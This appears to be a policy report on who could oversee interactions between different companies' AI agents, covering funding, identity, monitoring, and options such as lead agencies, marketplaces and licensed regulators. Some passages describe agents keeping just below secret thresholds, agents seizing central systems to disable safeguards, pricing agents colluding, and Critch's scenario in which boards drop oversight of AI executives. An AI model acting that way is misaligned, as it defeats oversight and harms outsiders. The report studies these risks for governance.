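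| Australian AI Safety Institute | Research, testing and advice | A$29.9 million announced in 2025 | What companies agree to share | None | Yes, in guidance |
| International network of institutes | Compare and improve tests | Members' own budgets | Members' results | None | Mostly individual models and agents |
| EU AI Office | Supervise providers of general-purpose models | European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | Fines and limits on sale | Mostly individual models |
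| IMDA's agentic AI framework | Advise organisations that use agents | Singapore's government | Consultation with industry | None, since the framework is voluntary | Mostly an organisation's own agents |
| Frontier Model Forum | Share safety knowledge among members | Member companies | Members' confidential reports | None | Possible, if members choose |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Its own charitable purpose | Donations | Research and workshops | None | Yes, its main subject |
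| White House accord | Companies' own commitments | Signatories | Auditors' access to each company | None | Each company's own controls |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | None yet | None yet | None yet | Undecided |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | UN resources and donations | Mostly published research | None | Could study it |

The bodies that deal most directly with interaction between AI systems, such as the standards groups and the Cooperative AI Foundation, have neither confidential records nor legal power. Efforts to control space debris were in a similar position when their main forum was a committee of space agencies, before the American radio regulator began adding satellite disposal rules to its licences.

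### Which actions have somebody in charge?

In the table below, a mandate means that a public body is formally assigned the work, even if it cannot force companies to cooperate. Monitoring has the widest gap, because existing duties don't extend beyond each company's own systems.

| Action | For one company's systems | Between different companies' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Mandate: NIST, for guidance | Mandate for standards: NIST. Volunteers for protocols: Agentic AI Foundation, IETF and W3C. Nobody issues identities that agents everywhere accept |
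| Evaluate | Mandate: national institutes and the EU AI Office | Volunteers: researchers and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with some guidance from Australia's institute |
| Monitor | Mandate: EU AI Office, through duties on providers | None |
| Report | Mandate: EU AI Office, for serious incidents. Voluntary in the US practices | Volunteers: public databases and, if members choose, the Frontier Model Forum |
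| Incentivise | Mandate: courts and the EU AI Office. Voluntary under the White House accord | Mandate: courts, after the harm and only if the victim can prove who caused it |

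## How could the shared infrastructure for AI agents be paid for?

Governments, charities and AI companies already fund research on how agents interact, but almost none of that money would pay to run a shared service. An identity issuer or a monitoring centre would need funding every year, and many of the people it protects would benefit without paying. Let's Encrypt, a free service that secures websites, shows that donors can sustain shared infrastructure when it is cheap to run. Agent identity would probably cost more per user, because someone would have to check who is behind each agent.

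### Money for research

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the British public body ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) and the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a fund of up to $10 million. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the fund (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The smaller grants are up to $300,000 and the larger ones up to $1 million, for one to two years (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*), so the fund could pay for as few as ten projects. The funders planned to choose the projects in autumn 2026.

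Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes four research areas:

- realistic environments in which researchers can watch many agents interact over long periods
- the science of agent networks, including how groups gain abilities that their members lack
- stress tests of the systems that handle agents' identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to detect harmful group behaviour, trace it to its source and stop it

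The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes from the funding call any solution that depends on one principal controlling all the agents. It also excludes commercial products, because the funders want to support work that markets would not do. Research funded by the call could make an identity service safer or cheaper to build, but a two-year grant cannot pay for a service that has to last for decades.

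ARIA has a larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, worth £49.8 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools that let agents negotiate and deal securely with strangers, and for the theory behind them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams working on tools and mentions two working on theory. Their work is open source by default, so anyone can inspect and build on it.

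The programme also includes a competition called the Arena. Agents score points for completing tasks with other agents without breaking security rules, such as a ban on leaking data, while "red teams" try to make them break the rules. The prize pool is £8 million, with £250,000 set aside each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. A separate contract to build the Arena is worth up to £10 million over three years, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

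ARIA does not expect to invite bids for production software and pilots until mid-2027. It hopes that market demand will keep the tools improving after the programme ends. That could work for a negotiation tool that companies want to buy, but it is less likely to work for monitoring, which protects people whether or not they pay for it.

### How Let's Encrypt pays its way

A web browser needs evidence that it has reached the right site before it sends a password there. Organisations called certificate authorities provide this evidence by checking who controls a site's domain name and signing a digital certificate. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind of certificate. Installing one could take over an hour, and more than half of page loads were still unencrypted.

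Two groups were trying to fix this, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They joined forces in 2013 and founded a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run Let's Encrypt. The following year Mozilla, the EFF and two technology companies, Akamai and Cisco, promised the first funding.

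ISRG also needed browsers to trust its certificates. New authorities could wait years for every device to recognise them, and buying an existing authority's trusted status would have cost between $1 million and $8 million. Aas and colleagues explain that ISRG instead persuaded an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015.

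Let's Encrypt spread because it was free and fully automated. A web server could request and renew its own certificate, so a hosting company could turn on encryption for all its customers. ISRG (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt now serves 762 million websites. The share of page loads that are encrypted has risen from 39% to more than 95% in many parts of the world, though ISRG does not claim all the credit.

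Automation also kept the service cheap. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, or just over a cent for each of the 223 million domain names it had covered by January 2019. At that rate, the $10 million research fund would have paid for more than three years of Let's Encrypt. Shared infrastructure may therefore need only modest funding, but someone has to provide it every year.

### Why agents have no equivalent

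Reid and colleagues call Let's Encrypt the closest parallel to what agents need. They find that nobody has the standing to bring the parties together or a way to fund the service. They suggest that a standards body could take this on with government money, but none has.

Verifying agents' identities is also harder than the job Let's Encrypt does. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain name, which a computer can do in seconds. It never checks which company or person is behind a site, because that means examining documents by hand. An agent's identity, however, is useful mainly if it leads to somebody who can answer for the agent. The usual ways to stop one person from registering many times rely on government documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and Reid and colleagues warn that these are not easy to scale.

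Let's Encrypt can also give certificates away because a domain name usually costs money. Someone who wants a million website addresses has to pay for most of them even if the certificates are free, whereas copying an agent costs almost nothing. A certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that Let's Encrypt has not solved phishing, in which fake sites trick people into giving up their passwords.

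Companies are supplying ways to identify agents where they can earn money from it. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things, and lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and the payments company Stripe have launched similar systems. These could cover a large share of online shopping, but they identify an agent only when it pays. They would have missed the shopper's agent in the washing-machine case because it bought nothing.

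### Paying to build a service

Grants suit research that has an uncertain result and produces nothing to sell, such as finding out whether sampled records can reveal a harmful pattern among agents from different companies. A prize can work when judges can score the result. Detecting collusion is a good candidate because one successful method could serve everyone. Prizes are less suited to an identity service, which has to keep working long after a contest ends.

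Under an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay an agreed price for a product that meets set requirements, usually before it is available in the quantity they need. The best-known example began in 2009 and covered vaccines against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to supply poorer countries. Companies received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they agreed to supply, which helped pay for factories, and no more than $3.50 for the rest, which kept the vaccine affordable.

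In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging, but the two vaccines may have differed in other ways, and Kremer had helped develop the idea of advance market commitments.

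Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the donors paid too much to two large companies, Pfizer and GSK. Both had developed their vaccines largely for sale in rich countries, so the scheme provides little evidence on whether a commitment leads to new inventions. It is better evidence that one can increase the supply of something that already exists. That may be enough for agent identity, since the technology exists and only a widely trusted issuer is missing.

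Several governments and companies could promise, for example, to buy 40 million registrations a year, at $0.50 each, from any service that met published requirements. They would spend $60 million over three years, or nothing if no service qualified. They would first have to agree on the requirements, including how to cancel the credentials of agents that run for months.

Exclusive rights, the main reward for developing orphan drugs, would be a poor way to pay for a standard. A credential is useful only if other agents recognise it, whereas a drug works for a patient even if nobody else takes it. If three companies each had an exclusive format used by a third of the agents, two agents meeting at random would share a format only a third of the time. Exclusivity would do less harm if it applied to a separate product, such as a program that analyses records kept in an open format.

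### What a fee would deter

Suppose an identity service costs $20 million a year and 40 million agents register. A yearly fee of $0.50 per agent would cover the cost. With the same fee, someone who wanted 1.5 million false identities, as many as there were agents on Moltbook, would have to pay $750,000 a year.

A higher fee deters more abuse but also drives away honest users. The next table assumes that there are 50 million honest agents, that fewer register as the fee rises, and that agents meet at random.

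| Yearly fee | Honest agents registered | Income | Cost of 1.5 million false identities | Meetings in which both agents are registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 million | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| $0.50 | 40 million | $20 million | $750,000 | 64% |
| $2 | 20 million | $40 million | $3 million | 16% |
| $5 | 8 million | $40 million | $7.5 million | 3% |

A company maximizing its income would charge at least $2, which would make the service useless in most meetings. This is a good reason to have a non-profit or a public body run it. Charging nothing gives the widest coverage, but someone else then has to provide $20 million a year.

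Even the $0.50 fee would do little to prevent small-scale abuse. A shop could buy praise from 100 false customers for $50. An honest person who runs 88 agents, the average for each known principal on Moltbook, would pay almost as much, $44. The service could let everyone register ten agents for free, but only if it knew which agents belonged to the same person. Otherwise the person with 1.5 million false identities could pose as 150,000 people and pay nothing. The fee therefore can't replace identity checks, though it can support them.

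A registration fee also doesn't affect what agents do after they register. Influencing their behavior requires a separate charge on conduct, such as a price for each delivery hold or a yearly fee on satellites.

### Deposits

A refundable deposit can make abuse more expensive without costing honest users more. Suppose each agent's principal pays a $5 deposit, which the service keeps for a year and invests at 5%. The deposits on 40 million agents come to $200 million and earn $10 million, half the cost of the service. A fee of $0.25 per agent covers the other half. An honest user pays the $0.25 and gives up $0.25 in interest, so the total is still $0.50.

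The person with 1.5 million false identities now has to pay $7.5 million in deposits. If the service detects half of the identities and keeps their deposits, the scheme costs $3.75 million on top of the original $750,000.

But a deposit requires somebody to decide which identities are false, hear appeals and look after $200 million, so it needs an institution with more authority than a fee does. It could also exclude people who cannot spare the money, since the honest person with 88 agents would have to put down $440.

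### Paying to keep other services running

Emergency stops should be rare, but paying for each one would give the team that carries them out a reason to halt other people's business too readily. Suppose a team that can halt activity across several platforms costs $5 million a year to run. If it receives $1 million per stop, it needs five stops a year to break even. A fixed yearly payment would remove this incentive, just as a subscription for a reserve antibiotic removes the drug maker's incentive to sell more of it. The contract would have to require regular drills, because a team that is paid whatever happens might otherwise let its skills decline.

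Membership dues could pay for monitoring, with warnings sent only to members. But small developers are the least likely to join, and their agents may be the ones that most need monitoring. Dues that rise with a company's size would make it easier for them to join, but would also make the service more dependent on its largest members.

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. A health ministry could refuse to buy a booking agent that cannot prove whom it acts for or that keeps no readable record of its agreements. Suppliers would pay for the changes and probably recover the money through their prices, so the ministry would not need a separate fund. Many suppliers would then offer the same features to other customers. But such a rule would not affect people who run free agents on their own computers, and a ministry cannot demand trusted credentials until somebody issues them.

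The table below lists a suggested way to pay for each of the five functions that open environments lack. The pairings of method and function are judgements, because funders have hardly tried these methods on infrastructure for agents.

| Function | Paying to build it | Paying to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | Advance purchase commitment | Fee and deposit for each agent |
| Reputation | Grants for designs that resist false praise | Dues from marketplaces that share records |
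| Emergency stops | Grants for procedures and joint drills | Fixed yearly payment |
| Monitoring | Prizes for detection methods | Dues, with public money for warnings that everyone should receive |
| Readable communication | Grants for translation tools | Developers' own budgets, under government purchasing rules |

### When companies fund their own oversight

AI companies are obvious funders because they have the money and much of the expertise. Google helps to pay for the $10 million fund through both Google DeepMind and Google.org. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropic funders, supported an earlier research fund of more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A company can benefit from such an arrangement without asking for false results, by steering money towards questions that suit it or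 by making the people who run a service afraid of losing its support.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. The $10 million call excludes research on unequal access to agents and on concentration of power. It also favours strengthening existing protocols over replacing them, which suits the companies that created them, including Google. But the call gives practical reasons for both choices. It also criticises protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent for putting usefulness ahead of security, a criticism that a company trying to protect its product would probably have left out.

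One safeguard is to have an outside organisation manage the money. Schmidt Sciences runs the $10 million call, and the Meridian Institute originally ran the earlier fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, has since announced new grants from the fund. An outside manager is therefore only a temporary safeguard unless the funders are required to replace it with another outside manager if it leaves.

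ISRG draws its funding and its directors from several sources. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of its income in 2018. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships made up 40%, grants 24% and contributions 23%, although the categories for the two years may not match exactly. ISRG has also received €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency for work on Let's Encrypt. Four of its ten directors come from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Mozilla and the hosting company OVHcloud, but the chair is independent. Multi-year commitments also help, because a sponsor bound by one cannot easily leave over a single unwelcome decision. Akamai and Cisco each renewed for three years in 2016, according to the Linux Foundation's *Let's Encrypt Leaves Beta*.

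Let's Encrypt is also protected because sponsors have little to gain from influencing it. Its software issues every certificate in the same way, and its staff cannot make exceptions. An automated identity service could work similarly, but this would be harder for a monitoring centre. It would have to decide whether two companies' agents were colluding and whether to name the companies, so a sponsor would have much more to gain from influence. ISRG's experience is therefore more reassuring about company money for identity than for monitoring.

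Governments can require companies to pay. American drug companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval, and they owe it whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so a company cannot punish the agency for a rejection by withholding the money. Critics still worry about the industry's influence on the FDA, because the two negotiate before Congress renews the fees every five years. A compulsory fee for AI agents would need a new law in each country that charged it.

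Governments can act sooner by adding their own money to a shared fund. Britain's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI follow human intentions, has £27 million from a coalition that includes public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and philanthropic funders, according to AISI, the British institute that set it up. A similar coalition could pay for a service and cap each member's share of the budget. If one company provided $12 million of a $20 million budget, its departure could close the service. With a 10% cap, the service would lose at most $2 million when a member left, which a modest reserve could cover until it found a replacement. A 10% cap requires at least ten funders, and since a few companies supply most of the leading models, some of the money would have to come from governments, charities or the businesses that use agents.

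## Should there be one owner, several or none?

Current mandates mostly cover interactions within one company's systems. Responsibility for interactions between different companies' systems could go to one lead agency, several independent bodies, each sector's existing regulator, the platforms where agents meet, or licensed private firms. Some AI researchers think well-designed systems could work out how to cooperate by themselves, which might leave a separate owner with little to do.

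An invented incident shows how these options differ. A French clinic's ordering agent asks a wholesaler for 200 bags of saline, gets no reply because of a network fault, and repeats the order 19 times. The wholesaler's agent sets aside 4,000 of its 10,000 bags and posts a low-stock warning. Ordering agents at Canadian clinics read the warning and buy the other 6,000 bags as a precaution. By morning, clinics that need saline cannot get it in either country, although there was plenty the night before. Three companies built the agents, two in France and one in Canada.

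### One lead agency

A single agency would give the clinics one place to report the problem and one body to blame if it happened again. Four organisations share leadership on antimicrobial resistance, so each can blame the others. The early internet had no single responsible agency either. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through thousands of computers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1989 that the lack of a focal point for internet security had made it harder to respond. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*, GAO also noted that no agency managed the internet as a whole, so the sites that owned the computers largely had to protect themselves.

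An agency's power usually stops at the border, though. A French agency could demand records from the two French companies but not from the Canadian one, and an international agency might take many years to create. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes an effort to agree on common rules for medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after 20 years, largely because governments could not coordinate the changes to their laws. Companies that want weak rules would also have only one agency to influence, and that agency may depend on them for information.

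Supporters of a single agency can reply that it doesn't need a treaty to begin. Two national agencies can agree to exchange records, and a country with a large market can set conditions on foreign companies that want to sell there, as the American satellite regulator does. Dividing the authority doesn't prevent capture, since a company then needs to win over only the body that supervises it. But capture does more damage when no second body can object.

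### Several centres

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that many people used. She found that the users often kept them in good condition without a central authority, by making their own rules and watching one another. She favoured polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies make rules and adjust to one another, partly because they know local conditions and can try different solutions.

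AI agents cause varied problems, and a rule that prevents false shortages of saline may do nothing about high petrol prices. Having several bodies also gives some protection against any one body's mistakes. If five bodies each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a harmful pattern, the chance that at least one notices it is 92%. The advantage disappears if the harm arises between companies and all five bodies look only inside them.

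Reid and colleagues write that under polycentric governance, an agent on the open web would have to connect to trusted services, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. Such governance would cover only those who volunteer, and even the tools that agents share may have no accountable author. Reid and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that among tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

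Companies that adopt the standards voluntarily can put pressure on others by refusing to deal with them, but this is hard to start. If only 20% of possible partners follow the standards, a company that insists on them loses the other 80%. The loss shrinks as more partners follow them. A government or another large buyer could help by being the first to insist on the standards. Ostrom's fishers mostly knew one another and expected to share the same water for years, an advantage that the principals of AI agents lack.

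### A regulator for each sector

Finance shows what a sector's own regulators can do about interacting software. In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, most of it within minutes. It then recovered much of the loss.

In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) found no single culprit for the 2010 flash crash. Chilton was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Traders were already nervous about Europe's economy, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. Other traders moved between markets to profit from price differences, and the disruption spread within minutes.

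The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Such a rule works badly when other programs react to its sales. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although no new investor wants to buy. The wholesaler's agent made a similar mistake when it counted a repeated order as new demand.

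The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, investigated the crash together. Their staff published preliminary findings after 12 days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). On June 10 the SEC (2010) approved a rule proposed by the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator. It required every American exchange to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Separate rules for halting the whole market already existed, but the crash had not triggered them.

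Two years later, the SEC approved a different design, called "limit up-limit down" (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). It prevents trades outside a price band instead of waiting for the price to move too far. The band is 5% for leading shares and 10% for others, and doubles at the start and end of the day, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. So at midday, a leading share that had been trading at $100 could not trade below $95 or above $105.

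The first rule took only five weeks because the SEC already had power over the exchanges, and the exchanges could see the trades. No regulator has a similar view of delivery slots or restaurant bookings. Agents also work across sectors. Even the flash crash involved two regulators, and the saline incident could involve health and competition authorities in two countries. Governments could name one regulator to lead each investigation, and the joint inquiry of 2010 suggests this can work. Some other body would still have to take the cases that belong to no sector.

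### Platforms as governors

A marketplace can make rules for every agent that trades on it, whatever the sector. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing whole agent markets around safety. They are concerned that a group of specialised agents could together match the full range of human abilities, even though none could alone, and that people might not recognise this immediately.

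In the proposed market, an agent's owner would have to prove their legal identity before the agent could enter. An agent would put down a bond before taking on a high-risk task, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause, so one that added largely redundant text to a shared database would pay a high fee for making everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. If activity became dangerous, the market would slow down particular agents or, in the worst case, halt everything inessential. The exact thresholds would stay secret so that agents could not keep just below them.

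A marketplace with these rules could have traced the 20 identical saline orders to one clinic and slowed the buying. But platforms earn money from activity. A marketplace that takes 2% of sales worth $10 million an hour loses $200,000 for every hour it halts trading, while much of the harm it prevents might have fallen on outsiders. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central systems and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. A platform would then share responsibility for safety with its overseers, which is probably safer than leaving the platform solely responsible.

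A platform can't control dealings that happen outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people planned them and how freely they connect to the human economy. It treats an unplanned, fully connected economy as the default, and a platform has the least power in that kind. Strict safety checks could even drive business there, because they make careful agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hope to offset this with safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

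### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly, but that industry should not decide for itself what counts as fair or safe. In their scheme, a government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators that can show they meet it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and any that misses the government's goal can lose its licence. Clark works for Anthropic, a company that such a scheme might regulate.

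The scheme could work across borders without a treaty. In one example, seven private regulators check whether face-recognition systems treat different groups equally. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Canada accepts all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the data audits. A company that hires one of the three statistical testers can sell in all three countries, while each country keeps its own standards.

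Interactions would be harder to cover, because each private regulator would see only its own clients. If five regulators had equal shares of the market and agents met at random, all three agents in a chain would have the same regulator only 4% of the time. Governments could make sharing records a condition of every licence. They would also have to set a goal for harm between the clients of different regulators, and nobody yet measures that harm.

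Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other weaknesses. A field with only two or three developers cannot support several competing regulators, and a regulator may go easy on the companies that pay it. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the American aviation authority's oversight was badly underfunded before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They reply that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that competing regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. The scheme still needs a public owner to set the goals and withdraw licences.

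### Could aligned systems manage without an owner?

A separate owner might be needed even if every developer's AI system were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its principal wanted. Alignment might seem enough to prevent incidents like the saline shortage, which none of the principals wanted, but in 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition could still end in disaster. In his story, companies gradually hand over their management to AI systems. At first, each board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check the AI's decisions, but the meetings slow the company down. Every board wants the others to keep their meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and they all drop them. The companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up things people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen.

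Other researchers questioned whether the systems in the story were aligned. Vanessa Kosoy thought the systems had failed their own users. Paul Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain the danger to its board and help to avoid it. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that tiny shortfalls add up. If a system chooses correctly 99.99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of making 10,000 choices without an error, and practically no chance of making a million. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error matters. The second assumption is too pessimistic if people can correct errors.

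Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much a company would gain by being ruthless. Christiano thought that preserving human values would cost very little. Suppose a company spends 1% of its returns on this and so grows by 9.9% a year instead of 10%. A ruthless rival that starts at the same size will be only about 5% larger after 50 years. Critch expected a bigger advantage in the early years of automation. If board meetings reduce growth from 50% to 40% a year, a rival without them will be twice as large after ten years.

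Kosoy's second reply was that people could ask their aligned systems to design cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy called this plausible, wanted more research on it, and accepted that systems aligned with different people might produce outcomes that were worse for everyone.

The dispute was about which research to do, but it affects how much work an owner would have. If Kosoy is right, the owner could concentrate on making sure developers align their own systems. Anthropic's translation experiment gives this view some support, since its best model almost always reached a truce with copies of itself. But agents would also have to recognise dishonest partners. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive, hostile agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage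 points.

Agents that cooperate perfectly can also harm outsiders, as pricing agents do when they collude to keep prices high. Better alignment might make such collusion more reliable. Kosoy's argument therefore weakens the case for an owner in situations where all the principals lose, as in the saline incident, but someone still needs to protect outsiders.

### A coordinator without legal power

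The Morris worm hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Twelve days later, an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, agreed with the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to set up a response team. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), now called CERT/CC, that December. It reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough experts for every type of computer and network, so a small centre should connect the people who could help.

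The National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* records that an informal network of internet users had dealt with the worm itself. The Software Engineering Institute's *CERT* (1990) explains that the hardest part of such an emergency is often communicating and coordinating between the affected sites.

CERT/CC cannot order a company to fix a security flaw, but it can publish the flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a normal deadline for publishing of 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. If the company does not reply, CERT/CC first warns other companies whose products depend on the flawed one, according to CERT/CC's *Overview of the Coordination Process*.

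Publication puts pressure on a company whose own customers are at risk. It would put less pressure on the maker of the French ordering agent, whose customers may not care that Canadian clinics ran short. Each of the three companies could also wait for another to change its agent. A similar body could still do much of the work that no one does in open environments.

| Missing function | What a coordinator could do | What needs legal authority |
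|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | Publish a common format and a list of reliable issuers | Making every principal register |
| Reputation | Set standards for records and investigate false praise | Making platforms hand over their records |
| Emergency stops | Keep a list of contacts, run drills and ask companies to stop | Ordering a stop and protecting those who carry it out from lawsuits |
| Monitoring | Combine records that companies volunteer and send out warnings | Demanding records from a company that refuses |
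| Readable communication | Publish formats and translation tools | Requiring a readable record of important deals |

The work in the middle column could start without a new law, but GAO's criticism suggests that it would not be enough. About six months after DARPA announced CERT, GAO still found no focal point for the whole internet. GAO recommended a group of government agencies to set security policy and direct the work.

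### Who could deal with the saline shortage?

The table compares the options on the five parts of ownership. The entries are judgements of how each option would do if it worked roughly as its supporters intend.

| Option | Mandate | Money | Information | Authority | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French lead agency | Clear, in France | National budget | Records of two companies | Over two companies | To the French government |
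| International agency | Clear, if both countries join | Members' contributions | All three companies, if the treaty allows | Whatever the treaty gives it | To member governments |
| Several centres | Overlapping, with possible gaps | Each body's own budget | Scattered unless they share it | Mostly over volunteers | Each for its own part |
| Health regulators | Medical supplies, in each country | National budgets | Clinics' and wholesaler's records | Over clinics and wholesaler, perhaps not developers | Each to its own government |
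| Marketplace | Sales on its own platform | Fees on sales | All the orders, if all were placed there | Can slow or exclude agents | To its owners and any outside overseers |
| Licensed private regulators | Their own clients | Clients' fees | Their own clients' records | Over clients, under licence | To the governments that license them |
| Aligned systems, no owner | None | Each company's own | What the agents tell one another | None | Each company to its own customers |
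| CERT-style coordinator | Warnings and coordination | Government grant | Voluntary reports | None, but it can publish | To its funder |

The marketplace could act fastest, because it could see the orders arrive and limit the buying that night. The health regulators could order the clinics and the wholesaler to release the bags, but each would first have to discover that the problem involved another country. A coordinator with contacts in both countries could tell them so within hours.

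These bodies could work together, but the clinics might then face the problem of many hands again, this time among the overseers. One of the bodies would need a duty to check for anything the others had missed. After the saline incident, it would have to say publicly which agents needed to change, and later report whether the companies had changed them.
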